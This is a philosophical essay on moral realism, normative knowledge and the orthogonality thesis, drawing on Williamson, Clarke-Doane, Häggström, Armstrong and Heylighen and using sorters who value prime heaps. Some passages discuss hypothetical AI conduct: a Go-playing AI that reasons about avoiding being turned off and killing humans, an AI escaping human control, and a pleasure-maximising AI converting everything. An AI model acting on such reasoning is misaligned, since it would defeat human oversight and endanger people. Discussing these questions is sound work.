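On the theory of facts Williamson prefers, two true sentences state the same fact if there is no possible situation in which one is true and the other false. Suppose that torturing people for fun is wrong in every possible situation. Seven is also prime in every possible situation, so the fact that torture for fun is wrong *is* the fact that 7 is prime, which Williamson calls "strange, but true". We can know a fact under one description and not another, as someone may know what furze is without realising that it is gorse. Williamson concludes that the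 difference between the normative and the non-normative lies in our words and thoughts, not in the world itself.

If he is right, every sorter already knows the fact that makes torture wrong, but knows it as a fact about pebbles and will keep acting on it as one.

Williamson's reply to Street also applies to words like "p-right". Street considers a view on which "good" refers to one natural property when we use it and to another when a community with different attitudes does. She says that this isn't genuine realism, because neither community would be making a mistake. Williamson compares this case to Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is some compound other than H₂O, and people call it "water". When they say "Water isn't H₂O" and we say "Water is H₂O", neither community is mistaken, but nobody concludes from this that chemistry depends on what people think.

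He calls properties like these "parochial", meaning that they matter only to some creatures. When a leopard catches an impala, it is a fact that this is good for the leopard and also a fact that it is bad for the impala. He thinks much ordinary human evaluation is like this. In morality we may aim at something more universal. Reflection took physics beyond the view from one planet, and he leaves open how far it can take us towards that aim.

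So Williamson can defend realism as Street defines it without saying that the sorters are wrong about anything. Whatever is p-right is really p-right. This defense will not satisfy someone who hoped realism would show that the sorters ought to care about people.

### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding what to do

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees that this kind of realism is true and easy to establish, but objects that it doesn't help us decide what to do.

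Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five, but there is another property, which he calls "ought-Twin", and we ought-Twin not to kill the one. (The sorters' "p-ought" would do as well.) Someone who knows all the facts about both properties and makes no mistakes about either still has to choose which to go by. It doesn't help to tell her that she ought to go by what she ought to do, because she also ought-Twin to go by what she ought-Twin to do.

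The argument doesn't depend on what anyone's words mean. Even if every community in the universe used "ought" for the same property, she couldn't learn from this fact about language whether to kill the one.

Clarke-Doane uses an example from Matti Eklund to answer realists who might say that one of the two properties is more natural, meaning that it marks a deeper division in the world. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word picks out a real chemical kind. We wouldn't infer that its members have better taste. And if "natural" is itself a word of praise, the other community can say that its own property is natural-Twin. Even if a realist denies that ought-Twin exists, an agent could still wonder whether to consult normative facts at all. People can know what they ought to do and feel no motivation to do it, but that doesn't answer Clarke-Doane's question,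 which is about how to decide, not about what moves us.

The most serious reply is that asking what to do just *is* asking what one ought to do, so once she has answered that, no further question remains. Clarke-Doane asks what it means for knowledge to "settle" a decision. If settling is one more factual relation, there is a settling-Twin relation too. If calling the matter settled expresses a commitment to act, then the commitment, rather than the fact, ends her deliberation. He thinks only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, because they hold that judgements about what to do express attitudes such as intentions rather than describe facts. An intention can end deliberation because she can't both kill the one and not kill him.

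A realist can accept part of this. Knowing a fact never makes the decision for anyone, whether the fact is about train times or values. But the conclusion in Carroll's story still followed from the premises, even though the tortoise never drew it. Similarly, the person who knows that she ought to kill the one and doesn't may be making a mistake, even though nothing she knows forces her to act. Clarke-Doane would agree that she does something wrong, but he would add that she avoids doing something wrong-Twin, and that we have yet to say why avoiding wrong matters more than avoiding wrong-Twin. Realists who believe in authoritative reasons think that it just does, and they have no further argument for this. However, a non-cognitivist who replies by expressing a commitment hasn't given the sorter an argument either.

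Clarke-Doane also doubts that we *need* normative knowledge to decide. Someone who sees a drowning child needs to know that the child will die without help and that she can help. It seems superfluous for her to check that helping would also be good.

### Existence, discovery and motivation

Many people who believe in objective values expect them to do more than exist. They expect any sufficiently intelligent being to find out about them and behave better as a result, as most sorters expected of their machines. Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, separates this hope into three claims:

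- **Realism.** There is an objectively true morality.
- **Cognitivism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- **Internalism.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows what it is will act on it.

(Philosophers usually use "cognitivism" for the weaker view that moral judgements express beliefs, and many internalists claim only that moral judgements provide *some* motivation.) Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, and says that if it held, we would live in a "beautifully benign world" where the laws of nature guaranteed that intelligent matter would strive for the good.

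He was replying to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argued in 2021 that a standard argument about the danger of AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that escaped human control would have to surpass us in nearly every area, including ethics, so it would surely realise that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips. But the claim that any intelligence can go with any goal is plausible only if "intelligence" means skill at achieving the goals an agent already has.

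Müller and Cannon imagine an AI that wants only to win at the board game Go. People readily suppose that the AI would work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also work out that killing all humans has negative utility, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

Häggström answers that the AI could consider these thoughts but would accept only the true ones. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, killing everyone doesn't have negative utility when it doesn't reduce the number of games won.

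This answer assumes that "utility" is relative to the AI's goal, as Häggström acknowledges, so he also considers readings on which it isn't. Killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, and it might reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering. The AI could see that both points are true and reply, "Yes, but so what". For Müller and Cannon to be right, there must be some truth to which no sufficiently intelligent agent would reply this way, and that requires all three claims to be true. Häggström concedes that if they are, much of his reasoning fails, because he had assumed that an AI could have a stable goal such as making paperclips.

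The following table applies the three claims to a very intelligent sorter, supposing that the true morality tells everyone to care about people.

| Do objective values exist? | Can he discover them? | Would knowing them change what he does? | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Goes on sorting, and is missing nothing |
| Yes | No | – | Goes on sorting, and can't find out that he shouldn't |
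| Yes | Yes | No | Learns that people matter, and goes on sorting |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Starts to care about people |

He behaves the same way in the first three rows, so we can't tell from his behaviour whether objective values exist. We also shouldn't assume that objective values would suit us. Nick Bostrom considered the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of value. If that were true, an AI that acted on it might convert us and everything else it could reach into whatever arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure.

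### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is part of the same discussion. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, notes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes twenty years to check is useless. Setting such exceptions aside, he defends the claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal *can exist*.

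The thesis doesn't imply that no goal is better than any other, though people sometimes think it does. It concerns which minds are possible, whereas realism concerns what is worth wanting. A brilliant sorter in the third row of the table is consistent with both. According to Armstrong, Bostrom argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume's followers are wrong about motivation and beliefs can move us without a desire.

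The thesis conflicts with the Tall Order, which implies that a capable sorter would be bound to give up sorting. According to Armstrong, anyone who denies the thesis has to believe that, for some goal, a society that badly wanted to build an efficient agent with that goal would fail every time, even with a million years and enormous resources. This is hard to believe when the goal is making prime heaps. Suppose a machine scores plans by their prime heaps. If we tell it that people matter, it will use the information to predict what people will do, but it won't change how it scores plans.

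An internalist may object that this machine doesn't really know that people matter. It knows which things humans call good and could pass any exam on the subject, but real moral knowledge would have motivated it. That is a possible view, but it keeps the claim that moral knowledge motivates by giving up the claim that enough intelligence would discover moral truths. If knowing that people matter includes caring about them, then extreme intelligence isn't enough to know it, and the machine goes on making heaps whether or not we say it has moral knowledge.

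There are also positions in between. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we could think of an agent's goals as moving while it reflects and perhaps coming to rest somewhere. If the orthogonality thesis is true, they could come to rest almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is true, there is only one resting place. But there might be several, in which case an agent's final goals would depend on its initial ones.

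### Whether intelligence and values develop separately

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to the orthogonality thesis without relying on objective values. He thinks an agent needs values to be intelligent at all, because without them it couldn't tell what to pay attention to.

A chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could examine them all, and real life offers far more possibilities than either. Animals cope because evolution has given them many separate likes and fears, such as a dislike of bitter berries, that rule out most options in advance. Heylighen thinks that large language models cope in a similar way. They learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and so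 absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to design a paperclip factory wouldn't propose using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it has learned would make that a plausible next step. An agent that judged everything by the number of paperclips would have no such guide for narrowing its options.

An intelligent agent seems to need shortcuts for ignoring most of its options, but those shortcuts can all serve a single goal. A chess program learns to recognise promising positions, where "promising" means likely to lead to a win. Experienced sorters surely have thousands of similar habits, such as checking first whether a heap divides by 3, and none of them involves any concern for people.

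Heylighen's point about language models is stronger, because it concerns systems that people have built. If a system gets its knowledge and its values from the same writing, we shouldn't expect the two to vary independently. This is about which minds we are likely to produce, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible. Even in these systems, the values depend on which writing they learn from. A model trained on the sorters' libraries would complete "A heap of 91 is" with "incorrect".
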